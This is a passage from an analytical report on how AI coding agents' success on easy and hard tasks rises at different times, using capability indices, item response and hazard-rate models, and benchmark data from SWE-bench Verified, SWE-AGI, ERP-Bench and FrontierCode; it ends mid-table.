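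The gap between the easy and hard success rates can be calculated at any time, but it is small both when agents fail nearly every task and when they pass nearly every task. The lag avoids that problem by measuring how long after agents reach a chosen success rate, such as half, on the easy tasks they reach it on the hard ones. It cannot be calculated until the hard frontier reaches that rate, and before then the evaluator can report only a minimum.

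The date when a frontier crosses a threshold is also uncertain. Fir's 95% interval runs from 46% to 66%, so the hard frontier may not have reached 50% yet. Because a model is released every four months, the date may also be up to four months later than developers could have built a model that good. One lucky score can make the date a release too early, so any model that appears to cross the threshold is worth rerunning.

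### Joining benchmarks into one scale

A single benchmark is useful for only part of the history, because early models fail nearly all its tasks and later ones pass nearly all of them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used 1,324 scores from 179 models to put 38 benchmarks on one scale. Its method became the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI keeps up to date.

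The method depends on overlap between the benchmarks used to test different models. Suppose one model was tested on an easy and a medium benchmark, and another on the medium one and a hard one. Their scores on the medium benchmark show which model is stronger, and this helps to place the easy and hard benchmarks relative to each other. With enough overlaps, a computer can estimate the position of every model and benchmark at once.

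Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula as

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty has an expected score of 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. ARC-AGI and WeirdML both have a difficulty of 145.4, but raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML.

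The formula uses only the difference between C and D, so adding the same number to every capability and difficulty would not change the predictions. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, and gives every other model a 90% interval. It leaves out models with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% give little information about a model's capability.

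In Epoch AI's list of record-holders, OpenAI's o3 was the first model to score above 145, in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 Pro was the first above 155, in December 2025. The frontier is therefore expected to reach 50% on a benchmark of difficulty 155 about eight months after it does so on one of difficulty 145. GPT-5.2 Pro's score was barely above 155, with an interval from 153.0 to 157.2. The first model whose whole interval lay above 155 was GPT-5.4 Pro, in March 2026, which would make the lag almost eleven months.

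Pooling makes one lucky benchmark result less important, but a single capability number cannot show that a model is unusually good at one kind of work. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its overall capability predicted, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. Epoch also publishes a version of the index for software engineering alone, which is more relevant to coding agents but uses fewer benchmarks.

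New results can also change old estimates, because Epoch AI fits all the models together. Gemini 3 Pro was about 2 points ahead of GPT-5.2 in an earlier Epoch dataset, but GPT-5.2 is slightly ahead in the later one. So a record in a pooled index is provisional, even if nobody tests the record-holder again.

### Testing whether progress has sped up

A frontier that covers several years can show whether the pace of progress has changed. Epoch AI first reported that, in April 2024, growth in the best ECI score accelerated by 90%. METR's time horizons showed a 40% acceleration in October of that year. In its original work on the index, Epoch looked for a single date when the slope changed, but acknowledged that a real acceleration might be more gradual.

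Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. Epoch fitted each curve to the earlier data and checked how well it predicted the following six months, then added another observation and repeated the test. This guards against choosing a complicated curve only because it fits past scores closely.

Epoch built the frontier in four ways. The first used only models that set a record on release, and the second used the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The third used the highest score to date on each day. The fourth connected the records with sloping lines, so that more frequent releases alone would not look like faster progress. The main conclusions were the same with all four.

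Progress accelerated on three of the four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizons, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Two straight lines described the data best, one for reasoning models, which generate long working before they answer, and one for all other models. On the ECI, the frontier rose by 14 points a year for reasoning models and by 6 for the others. But several steadily accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so it is unclear from the data whether progress sped up once or kept speeding up.

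WeirdML, the fourth measure, showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and recent training has not focused on that kind of work. It also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change would be hard to detect. The measures that did show acceleration cover mostly programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can train models on the results, so progress may have been slower in other areas.

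Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists METR's time horizons among the inputs to the ECI, so the two measures now overlap, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

### Whether the vertical scale has equal steps

Saying that the pace of progress has doubled assumes that each point on the scale represents the same amount of improvement. The objection is that benchmark results can rank models but cannot show how much better one is than another.

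Suppose someone stretched the ECI so that every distance above 150 doubled, and adjusted the formula for expected scores to match. The predictions and the ranking of models would stay the same, but progress since GPT-5 would look twice as fast. Only the assumption that all benchmarks follow the same S-shaped curve rules out the stretched scale, and real benchmarks follow that curve only roughly.

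Progress can look linear or exponential depending on the scale. Ho and colleagues found that capability on their original scale rose in a straight line, by about 0.55 units a year. They also found that they could estimate a model's time horizon from its capability with a simple exponential formula. By that formula, the same yearly gain multiplies the time horizon by 7.6.

Researchers design new benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time, and many of those introduced since 2024 test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. If reasoning models are especially good at these tasks, part of their faster rise on a pooled index may come from the change in benchmarks.

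Epoch AI says the ECI is linear, so a jump from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It accepts that other measures people care about, such as time horizons, need not rise linearly with the ECI. But saying that equal jumps are equally impressive only restates the assumption in dispute, because the benchmark data include no separate measure of how impressive a jump is.

The index can be defended more modestly as a tool for predicting scores. On any one benchmark, each additional ECI point adds the same amount to the log-odds of success, a scale on which a move from 90% to 99% is large. Each point therefore has a definite meaning, though a narrower one than "capability". The predictions are also fairly good, with capability estimates explaining 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons. Under this interpretation, a claim that progress has doubled its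 pace refers to log-odds on these benchmarks, and it may not hold for the value of the work or the difficulty of the next advance.

Comparing the dates when models first reached a given score avoids most of the dispute over the scale. Stretching the scale doesn't change which model first scored 50% on a set of tasks or when it was released, and the months between two dates are equal units. A gap in percentage points is also easy to interpret as a difference in the share of tasks solved, but it doesn't show how much agents would have to improve to close it.

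## Why success on easy and hard tasks rises at different times

Success rates on easy and hard tasks can rise at different times even if agents improve steadily. Early on, agents gain mostly on easy tasks and still fail nearly all the hard ones. Later, they pass nearly every easy task, so further gains come mostly on hard ones. An item response model, which predicts success from an agent's ability and a task's difficulty, explains this pattern.

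### One gain in ability, two different curves

The simplest item response model gives the chance of success as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty)))

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task when its capability equals the task's difficulty. This is the same as in Epoch AI's formula for benchmark scores, except that here each task has its own difficulty.

The model comes from educational testing, where each student has an ability and each exam question has a difficulty. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) applied it to coding agents on four benchmarks in *Agent Psychometrics*. They treated an agent's ability as the sum of one number for the language model and one for the scaffold, which lets them predict results for a new pairing of a known language model with a known scaffold.

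Suppose easy tasks have a difficulty of 0, hard tasks have a difficulty of 5, and three successive agents have abilities of 2, 4 and 6.

| Ability | Easy success | Hard success | Gap | Easy log-odds | Hard log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 5% | 83 points | 2 | −3 |
| 4 | 98% | 27% | 71 points | 4 | −1 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 73% | 27 points | 6 | 1 |

From the second agent to the third, ability rises by 2 in both tiers, but the success rate rises by less than 2 points on easy tasks and by 46 points on hard ones. Someone who followed only one curve would therefore see a stall on easy tasks or a leap on hard ones.

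The small gain on easy tasks can still matter to a team that delegates thousands of small fixes. Out of 1,000 easy tasks, the three agents would fail about 119, 18, and 2 or 3, respectively.

The slope of each curve is p(1−p), where p is the agent's success rate. It peaks at 0.25 when the agent passes half the time and falls towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1. For the agent with ability 4, the slope is 0.018 on easy tasks and 0.197 on hard ones, so a small improvement in ability adds about eleven times as many percentage points on hard tasks as on easy ones. Since p(1−p) also measures how much results vary between runs, a small improvement raises success most on the tasks where results vary most.

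The last two columns of the table show the log-odds, which are the natural logarithm of p/(1−p). Rearranging the formula gives

log-odds = ability − difficulty

A gain of 2 in ability adds 2 to the log-odds of success on every task, so the easy-task and hard-task curves stay 5 units apart when plotted in log-odds.

If ability grows at a steady rate, the lag between the easy and hard frontiers is their difference in difficulty divided by that rate. With a difference of 5 units and growth of 2 units a year, the success rate on hard tasks would reach 50% two and a half years after the rate on easy tasks.

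### Comparing gains in log-odds

Unequal gains in log-odds may show that agents have improved more on one tier than on the other, but unequal gains in percentage points do not.

In the previous section's invented example, the easy frontier rose from 42% to 88% between Alder and Elm, and the hard frontier rose from 6% to 41%. Those gains are 46 and 35 percentage points, but they are 2.3 and 2.4 in log-odds, so the test shows no sign of unequal progress. After Elm, the hard frontier gained another 0.6 in log-odds while the easy one did not change. With 100 tasks in each tier, that difference could be luck.

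Log-odds are hard to measure when success rates are near 0% or 100%. With N tasks of similar difficulty and one run each, the standard error is roughly 1/√(N × p(1−p)), where p is the success rate. For 100 tasks, this is about 0.2 at a success rate of 27% and 0.7 at 98%. An agent with a true rate of 99.75% has a 78% chance of passing all 100 easy tasks, which would make its measured log-odds infinite. It would take around 4,000 runs to see about ten failures from this agent. A benchmark with a few dozen easy tasks therefore can't show whether progress has stalled at the top of the easy tier.

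Percentage points and log-odds can disagree about which of two drops in success is larger. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave a language model lists of 24 or 48 arithmetic steps and checked whether it got all of the first 24 right. When each step used the previous result, the longer list lowered success by 9.5 percentage points. When the steps were independent, it lowered success by only 3.6 points, but from 99.9%, which made the drop larger in log-odds. Zhao had planned to test which kind of task was more sensitive to length, and reported the result as inconclusive.

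Psychologists have faced this problem for decades. *On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) argued that researchers who compare response probabilities must specify how probability relates to the underlying quantity they are studying. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) shows how ignoring this relationship can lead to wrong conclusions about forgetting and ageing.

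As with the ECI, the choice of scale affects which gain looks larger. If success rates rise on both easy and hard tasks but stay lower on the hard ones, some rescaling will always make the two gains equal. No rescaling can do so if a new agent does better on hard tasks and worse on easy ones. Log-odds are the right scale only if the item response model is roughly correct.

Some evidence supports the model. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, fitted it to 497 agents and 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks. Given a randomly chosen successful attempt and a randomly chosen failed one, the fitted model assigned the successful attempt a higher chance of success 93.7% of the time. When they gave every task the same difficulty, the figure dropped to 71.5%. One number per agent and one per task thus capture much of the pattern. But this measure depends only on the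 order of the predictions, so it cannot confirm that log-odds are the right scale.

### Unequal gains that come from the mix of tasks

Even if the item response model is exactly right for each task, it may not hold for a tier's average. For example, half the hard tasks could have a difficulty of 2 and the other half 8, and the average would still be 5.

| Ability | Difficulty 2 | Difficulty 8 | Whole hard tier | Tier log-odds |
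|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.2% | 25% | −1.1 |
| 4 | 88% | 2% | 45% | −0.2 |
| 6 | 98% | 12% | 55% | 0.2 |

Every task gains 2 in log-odds at each step, but the hard tier as a whole gains only 0.9 and then 0.4. An evaluator who compared this tier with a uniform easy tier would wrongly conclude that progress on hard tasks was slower and declining. The effect is milder when difficulties are spread more smoothly. If they follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2, a gain of 2 in ability raises the tier's log-odds by about 1.25 near the middle of the curve.

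Each tier probably contains tasks of widely varying difficulty, because difficulty is hard to judge in advance. Krsteski and Meyer tried to predict the fitted difficulties from task descriptions and other information available before any agent runs. Their best method reached a rank correlation of 0.40 (1 would be a perfect ordering), and 0.23 on unseen benchmarks. Human labellers may do better, but are unlikely to sort tasks perfectly.

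The remedy is to estimate each task's difficulty instead of using tier averages. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) do this for METR's tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Their model predicts a typical difficulty from the time a task takes a human and allows individual tasks to deviate from it. They average over these deviations to get the success rate for tasks of a given length.

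They also use a simpler model as a baseline, which assumes that success falls with task length at the same rate for every agent. This assumption makes its curves for short and long tasks parallel in log-odds, whatever the agents' actual results, so a chart of these fitted curves is no evidence that the tiers advanced together. An evaluator needs the observed pass rates, or a model that allows the tiers to progress at different rates, to test whether they did.

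Krsteski and Meyer note that fitted difficulty can also reflect factors other than the work itself, such as impossible tasks, strict scoring and familiarity. For example, if 5% of the tasks in an easy tier are faulty and reject every solution, the success rate on that tier cannot exceed 95%, however good the agents become.

### A reliability ceiling on easy tasks

Agents may also fail now and then at tasks well within their ability. A simple way to represent this is to multiply the item response formula by a ceiling c:

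p = c / (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty)))

In one analysis, METR set c to 0.995. It chose this value without much care, drawing on human reliability research that suggests people make a mistake on one in every 100 to 200 trivial tasks.

With a ceiling of 97%, the three agents in the first example would score 85%, 95% and 97% on easy tasks. Their two gains in log-odds, each 2 without the ceiling, would shrink to 1.2 and 0.4. On hard tasks they would gain 2.0 and 1.9, almost as much as without the ceiling. Gains on easy and hard tasks would then differ in log-odds as well as in percentage points, because whatever causes the agents' slips had not improved.

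Ignoring a ceiling on success rates can also distort estimates for hard tasks. A logistic curve without a ceiling gives failures on trivial tasks almost no probability, so a few such failures flatten the whole fitted curve. In METR's data, this appears to have raised one model's estimated 50% time horizon from 9 to 12 hours.

If a ceiling exists, making tasks even easier will not reduce the failure rate, and repeated runs will produce failures on different tasks. Suppose an agent attempts 100 trivial tasks five times each and fails 15 of the 500 runs. Random slips at a rate of 3% would typically affect about 14 different tasks, whereas three faulty tasks that fail every time would account for all 15 failures. Seeing the same ceiling across several generations of models would be stronger evidence than seeing it in a single model.

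### Training on problems with checkable answers

AI companies improve agents partly by having them attempt tasks and rewarding success. This works best when a computer can check the result, for example by running thorough tests on a program. If most of a benchmark's hard tasks can be checked this way, while its easy ones require judgement about what a user wants, training could raise success on the hard tasks faster. The opposite mix would favour the easy tasks.

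Training may also favour hard tasks because models have less left to learn from easy ones. If an agent passes every attempt at a task, or fails every attempt, the results do not show which of its actions to encourage. Krsteski and Meyer describe training methods that select tasks neither too easy nor too hard for the current model. As models improve, these methods select harder tasks and train less on the remaining failures in easy ones.

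In the item response model, this kind of training makes particular tasks less difficult for newer agents. A single ability number per agent cannot describe this change, because an agent may improve a lot on one kind of work and hardly at all on another.

To test this explanation, an evaluator could sort tasks by both difficulty and how easily a computer can check them. If checkable tasks show larger gains in log-odds in both tiers, training is the likely cause. If hard tasks gain more whether or not a computer can check them, another cause is involved. Kwa and colleagues found an early hint in 2025 when they read through failed attempts and noticed that agents still struggled where feedback was unclear or they had to seek out information themselves.

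Newly written tasks provide a further check. If agents improve much more on old, public tasks than on new ones of the same kind, they may have learned those particular tasks rather than a general skill.

### Extra computation on hard problems

Simple tasks may require little reasoning, so the extra text that reasoning models generate before they answer would help mainly on hard tasks.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested this on a task that is hard only because it is long. Each model received a dictionary that assigns numbers to common words. It then had to look up the words it was given and keep a running total of their numbers. The task required no outside knowledge or planning, and most models got the first step right almost every time.

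DeepSeek-V3, answering without written reasoning, could not complete four steps at once. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version of the same model, completed more than 100. R1 was also trained differently from V3, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of computation. Among the leading reasoning models of the time, Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432 steps and GPT-5 more than 2,100. A benchmark of single look-ups would have shown almost no difference between these four models.

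A cleaner test is to run one model at several levels of reasoning effort on both tiers. The model's training stays the same, so any change comes from the extra computation. If higher effort adds 0.2 to the log-odds on easy tasks and 1.5 on hard ones, extra computation can raise success by different amounts on the two tiers. An evaluator could then compare several generations of models using the same computation budget. If most of the difference between the tiers disappears, extra computation was probably the main cause.

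### Errors that accumulate over many steps

Hard tasks often take more steps than easy ones, which gives an agent more chances to make a mistake. If each step succeeds with probability q and any mistake ruins the whole task, an agent completes n steps with probability qⁿ. Sinha and colleagues turn this around to find how long a task can be before success falls to a given level s:

number of steps = ln(s) / ln(q)

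An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. At 99.5%, it has the same chance of completing a 138-step task. The half-point improvement doubles the length of task the agent can complete half the time, but it would barely change the agent's success rate on short tasks.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to tasks measured by the time they take a human. Suppose an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute of human work. Then its chance of completing a task of length t is

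p = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the 50% time horizon. Ord compares h to the half-life of a radioactive substance, the time in which half of its atoms decay. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The model also predicts how long a task can be if the agent has to be more reliable. Setting p to 0.8 gives

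t = h × ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) = 0.32h

An agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours would thus have an 80% horizon of about 3.2 hours, a 90% horizon of about 1.5 hours and a 99% horizon of less than 9 minutes. Ord estimated that the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did, if horizons kept doubling every seven months. Faster doubling would shorten the delay proportionally. Kwa and colleagues measured 80% horizons that were a quarter to a sixth of the 50% horizons, a bigger drop than the model predicts.

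The next table follows a 6-minute task and an 8-hour task as the 50% horizon quadruples twice.

| 50% horizon | 6-minute task | 8-hour task | Log-odds, 6 minutes | Log-odds, 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 93.3% | 0.4% | 2.6 | −5.5 |
| 4 hours | 98.3% | 25% | 4.0 | −1.1 |
| 16 hours | 99.6% | 71% | 5.4 | 0.9 |

The success rates look much like those of the item response model, but the log-odds do not. The short task's log-odds rise by 1.4 at each step, while the long task's rise by 4.4 and then 2.0. At each step, the agent's failure rate per minute falls to a quarter of its previous value on both short and long tasks. Larger log-odds gains on hard tasks can therefore come from the same proportional drop in failure rate across all tasks. Under Ord's model, plotting the logarithm of −ln(p) instead of the log-odds makes the two curves parallel.

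The model assumes that an agent never recovers from a mistake. Real coding agents can run tests and correct their work, so fewer of their errors cause failure. If an agent makes a potentially fatal error on 1% of steps but corrects 90% of those errors in time, its effective error rate is 0.1%, and its 50% horizon grows from 69 steps to 693.

### A failure rate that changes during a task

The risk of failure need not stay the same throughout a task. An agent might make most of its mistakes early, while working out what the user wants, or it might lose track of its work as the record grows longer. The Weibull model allows for both by adding a shape parameter k:

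p = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

With k = 1, this is Ord's constant-rate model. The failure rate falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours, the value of k makes a large difference to the success rate on short tasks.

| k | Failure rate during the task | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Falls | 1.5 hours | 31 seconds |
| 1 | Constant | 3.2 hours | 8.7 minutes |
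| 1.5 | Rises | 4.7 hours | 36 minutes |

A low k also slows progress on easy tasks. When the 50% horizon doubles, failures on very short tasks fall by a factor of about 2^k. That halves them if k is 1, but cuts them by only about a third if k is 0.6. The success rate on easy tasks could then seem stuck just below 100% even if there is no fixed ceiling.

Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, later dropped the constant rate in favour of a falling one, after new estimates for METR's data put k at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. METR's own curve fits those data about equally well. It is an item response model in which difficulty rises with the logarithm of human time, and can be written as

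p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls with length. The two curves nearly agree in the middle but not at the ends. Ord notes that the Weibull model puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of what METR's curve implies.

The failure rate can fall across a set of tasks even if it is constant within each task. Suppose that at every length half the tasks are treacherous, with a half-life of 30 minutes, and half are straightforward, with a half-life of 8 hours. The agent would pass 58% of one-hour tasks, 45% of two-hour tasks and 36% of four-hour tasks. A single constant rate for all tasks would predict 34% at two hours, the square of 58%. The overall failure rate seems to fall because successes on longer tasks come increasingly from the straightforward half.

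Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first essay. Zhao proves that fitting the curve more closely cannot rule it out, because a curve that suggests a falling failure rate is also compatible with a constant or even rising rate within each task.

Repeated runs can help distinguish these explanations. If the failure rate is constant, an agent is as likely to pass two runs of a one-hour task as one run of a two-hour task. In the example, the agent passes both runs on 45% of one-hour tasks, which matches its success rate on two-hour tasks. A higher figure for the two runs would indicate a rising failure rate, and a lower figure a falling one. Zhao applied a test of this kind to METR's data and found no evidence of a falling rate.

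Even this test assumes that the first hour of a long task is no harder than a whole one-hour task. Zhao's arithmetic experiments show that this assumption can fail. In the first, the model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task had 24 steps, but in only 573 of 800 when it had 48. A second model dropped further, by 32 percentage points, when the task grew from 48 to 96 steps. Longer lists in the prompt accounted for more of the loss than anything else. A large codebase or a long set of requirements might have a similar effect in coding tasks, though these experiments tested only arithmetic.

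Mistakes can also lead to more mistakes. When Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong answers into a model's record of earlier turns, its later answers became less accurate. Models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect. Extra computation may therefore help on long tasks partly by preventing one mistake from causing the next.

An evaluator can test whether accumulated errors explain failures on hard tasks by checking the work at fixed points and restarting the agent from a correct intermediate state. When Zhao gave the model the right answer to step 24 and asked for the next 24 steps as a new task, its error rate returned to the level of a short task. If restarts also improve a coding agent's success on hard tasks, accumulated errors are probably a large part of the problem. If the agent still fails at one stage, such as diagnosing an unusual bug, that stage is probably hard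 in itself.

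## Evidence from benchmarks that label tasks easy, medium and hard

SWE-bench Verified has one of the longest public records of agents' success on coding tasks sorted by difficulty. OpenAI released it in August 2024, and by September 2026 the best agents were passing 97% of its 500 tasks. Its difficulty labels are estimates of how long each fix would take a human.

### How SWE-bench Verified got its time bands

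For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 Python developers checked 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench, with three of them reviewing each task. They also estimated how long a developer would need to decide on a fix and write it. The estimates assume an engineer who can find the solution, and OpenAI expects that typical engineers would fail some of the tasks.

The table gives the size of each band as listed in Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a leaderboard page. The average number of lines changed in the human fix comes from Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*

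| Estimated time | Tasks | Lines changed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 194 | 5 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 261 | 14 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 42 | 50 |
| Over 4 hours | 3 | not given |

(OpenAI counts 196 tasks in the shortest band.)

The estimated times may be too short. Brand and Denain report that METR had engineers fix four of the "under 15 minutes" issues, and the fixes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Four tasks are too few to correct the labels, but it is safer to read the bands as a rough ranking than as actual durations.

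The long tasks in SWE-bench Verified are also an unusual selection, with exceptionally clear instructions. OpenAI removed every task that a reviewer had flagged for a vague description or unfair tests, then kept as many of the remaining long tasks as it could. About 22% of the 1,699 tasks, or some 377, had estimates of more than an hour, and only 45 of those were kept. That is roughly one in eight, compared with more than a third of the shorter tasks.

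### Success in each band from 2024 to 2026

Most scores from 2024 cover the whole benchmark. When the benchmark launched, OpenAI's GPT-4o passed 33.2% of the tasks with its best open-source scaffold. By December, several of the top ten systems listed by Ganhotra (2024) were close to 50%. OpenAI published a chart of results by difficulty, but it averages over several scaffolds, so it doesn't give any single agent's success rate.

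Later models with similar overall scores give a rough estimate of how the best agents of 2024 did on short and long tasks. On Vals AI's leaderboard, GPT OSS 120B passed 33.6% of all tasks, including 46% of the shortest ones and 14% of those estimated at one to four hours. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning passed 52.8% of all tasks, including 71% of the shortest and 14% of the one-to-four-hour ones. If the best agents of 2024 had a similar pattern of success, they passed just under half of the shortest tasks in August and about 70% in December, while their success rate on the long tasks stayed somewhere near 10%.

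The data are much better from mid-2025 onward. Vals AI published results by difficulty band for 88 entries, nearly all run in the same minimal scaffold, whose only tool is a command line. When it came out, each model below had the highest score in at least one band among the models Vals AI tested.

| Model | Release | Under 15 min | 15 min to 1 h | 1 to 4 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 76% | 52% | 17% |
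| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 84% | 65% | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 88% | 74% | 43% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 90% | 73% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | by early June 2026 | 93% | 88% | 74% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 96% | 95% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 98% | 97% | 90% |

Between Gemini 3 Pro and Fable 5, the success rate rose by 8 percentage points on the shortest tasks and by 50 on the one-to-four-hour tasks. The frontier success rate probably crossed 50% on the shortest tasks between August and December 2024, and on the one-to-four-hour tasks in February 2026, about 14 to 18 months later. The February 2026 crossing is uncertain because GPT-5.3 Codex's 55% is based on 23 successes in 42 tasks, with a margin of error of about 15 points.

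It is harder to tell whether agents improved more on long tasks than on short ones after accounting for the limited room for improvement near 100%. From Gemini 3 Pro to Fable 5, the log-odds of success rose by 1.2 on the shortest tasks and by 2.9 on the long ones, which suggests faster progress on long tasks. From Gemini 3 Pro to Opus 5, the gains are 1.9 and 2.5, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance. Switching from Fable 5 to Opus 5 changes the result on only about five tasks.

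By 1 September 2026, seven models had scored at least 95%, and Vals AI stopped testing new models on the benchmark. The time labels also no longer predicted which tasks the best agents would fail. DeepSeek V4 Pro passed all 45 tasks rated at more than an hour but only 95% of those rated at 15 minutes to an hour. Task length didn't cause the last few failures, some of which may be due to faulty tests.

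Two things make the long-run rise in the table less certain. First, the 2024 scores come from different scaffolds, which can change a score substantially. Brand and Denain note that GPT-4o scored 23% in one scaffold and 33.2% in another. Second, the tasks are old and public. Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier, and nearly half come from Django, so newer models have probably seen much of the code and some of the fixes during training. Memorization may therefore explain part of the improvement in every band. OpenAI has since stopped using the benchmark and explains why in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*.

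### Building whole programs

An agent that does well on one benchmark's "easy" tasks can fail all of another's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 83% of the shortest tasks in SWE-bench Verified but none of the six easy tasks in SWE-AGI, where agents build whole programs from published standards.

An easy task in SWE-AGI is something like a CSV parser, which takes around a thousand lines of code. A hard one might be an interpreter for a large part of JavaScript. The agents write in MoonBit, a young language with few existing libraries. Zhang and colleagues chose it so that agents would have to work from the standard instead of recalling or copying a similar program.

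They ran four leading agents on all 22 tasks, using Codex CLI for the OpenAI models and Claude Code for the Anthropic ones.

| Model | Easy (6 tasks) | Medium (8 tasks) | Hard (8 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 | 3 | 1 |

These four agents all passed every task in the easy tier, so it cannot rank them. It does separate them from six other models, none of which passed more than two of the six easy tasks. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 have the same score on the easy tier, although Opus 4.6 passed five more of the other tasks.

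The frontier on hard tasks is 5 out of 8, or 62.5%. With one reported result per task, the 95% interval runs from about 31% to 86%. The agents succeeded on different tasks. Opus 4.6 passed three that at least one OpenAI agent failed, including a parser for web pages. Together, the four agents passed every hard task except the JavaScript interpreter. GPT-5.2 Codex worked on the interpreter for 42 hours, wrote more than 33,000 lines and passed 604 of the 618 tests.

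A single failed test is enough to fail a task, so near misses count as failures. GPT-5.3 Codex failed a hard task, a program for solving logic problems, after passing 4,295 of 4,312 tests. Hard tasks average about 1,950 tests, compared with about 270 for easy ones. Part of the drop from easy to hard may therefore come from the greater number of details an agent has to get right, rather than from any single part being too difficult for it. However, the chance to resubmit probably raised these success rates.

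### Difficulty set by a program

*Anchor* (Rana and Ivanov, 2026) instead uses a computer program to generate tasks and set their difficulty. Rana and Ivanov used it to build ERP-Bench, a set of 300 tasks in Odoo, software that companies use to manage orders, stock and production. Ten freelance specialists described typical work, and the program then varied details such as the number of customers, the shortage of supplies and whether the company had to manufacture the goods itself. A solver confirmed that each task had a valid solution before any agent tried it.

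In one easy task, four customers order 32 sound-absorbing panels in total, but the warehouse holds only 27. The agent has to record the orders, pick a supplier that can deliver on time and buy enough panels without breaking the company's profit rule. In one type of hard task, the main assembly line has broken down and the agent has to move production to other lines before the customers' deadlines.

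Rana and Ivanov tested five models as three kinds of agent. Coding agents wrote scripts that operated Odoo directly, browser agents used its web pages, and computer-use agents worked from screenshots with a mouse and keyboard. They planned for each combination of model and agent type to attempt every task five times, which produced 16,159 attempts.

| Tier | Tasks | Attempts | One-shot success |
|---|---|---|---|
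| Easy | 50 | 2,689 | 35.6% |
| Medium | 166 | 8,949 | 17.8% |
| Hard | 84 | 4,521 | 7.8% |

These figures average over strong and weak agents, so they are well below the frontier. The best coding agent, which used GPT-5.5, succeeded on 43.4% of its attempts across all tiers, compared with a pooled rate of 35.6% on easy tasks alone. The pooled figures also include 1,159 attempts by two computer-use agents that never succeeded and that the researchers stopped early. Without those attempts, the rates would be about 38% on easy tasks, 19% on medium tasks and 8% on hard tasks.

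Among coding agents alone, Rana and Ivanov report that 70.5% of the easy tasks and 22.3% of the hard ones were solved at least once in five attempts. The drop therefore doesn't come only from including agents that struggle with web pages. All three kinds of agent did worse on the harder tiers, which is good evidence that the program's labels reflect real differences in difficulty.

ERP-Bench tests coding only indirectly, since the agents write scripts to manage a business and don't repair or extend software. It also tested models from a single period, so it shows a gap between easy and hard tasks but not how the gap is changing.

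### FrontierCode's nested subsets

FrontierCode is a benchmark from Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, for which maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote 150 tasks and spent more than 40 hours on each. The 50 hardest tasks form the Diamond subset, the 100 hardest form Main, and all 150 form Extended. The announcement doesn't explain how Cognition ranked the tasks. If it ranked them by how often current models failed, those models would score low on Diamond partly because Cognition had picked tasks they fail.

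FrontierCode's headline figures are average scores over five runs, not pass rates, and use whichever reasoning effort suits each model best. Each task has a list of weighted criteria, some of which are blockers that a change must meet for a maintainer to accept it. A run that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other run scores the total weight of the criteria it meets. Cognition also calculates a pass rate, the share of runs that clear every blocker, which can be considerably higher than the score.

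When FrontierCode launched in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 13.4% on Diamond, 34.3% on Main and 51.8% on Extended. Main contains Diamond and Extended contains both, so the score falls more sharply with difficulty than these three numbers show. Subtracting the overlap gives approximate scores for three separate groups of 50 tasks.

| Tasks | Claude Opus 4.8 | Kimi K2.6 |
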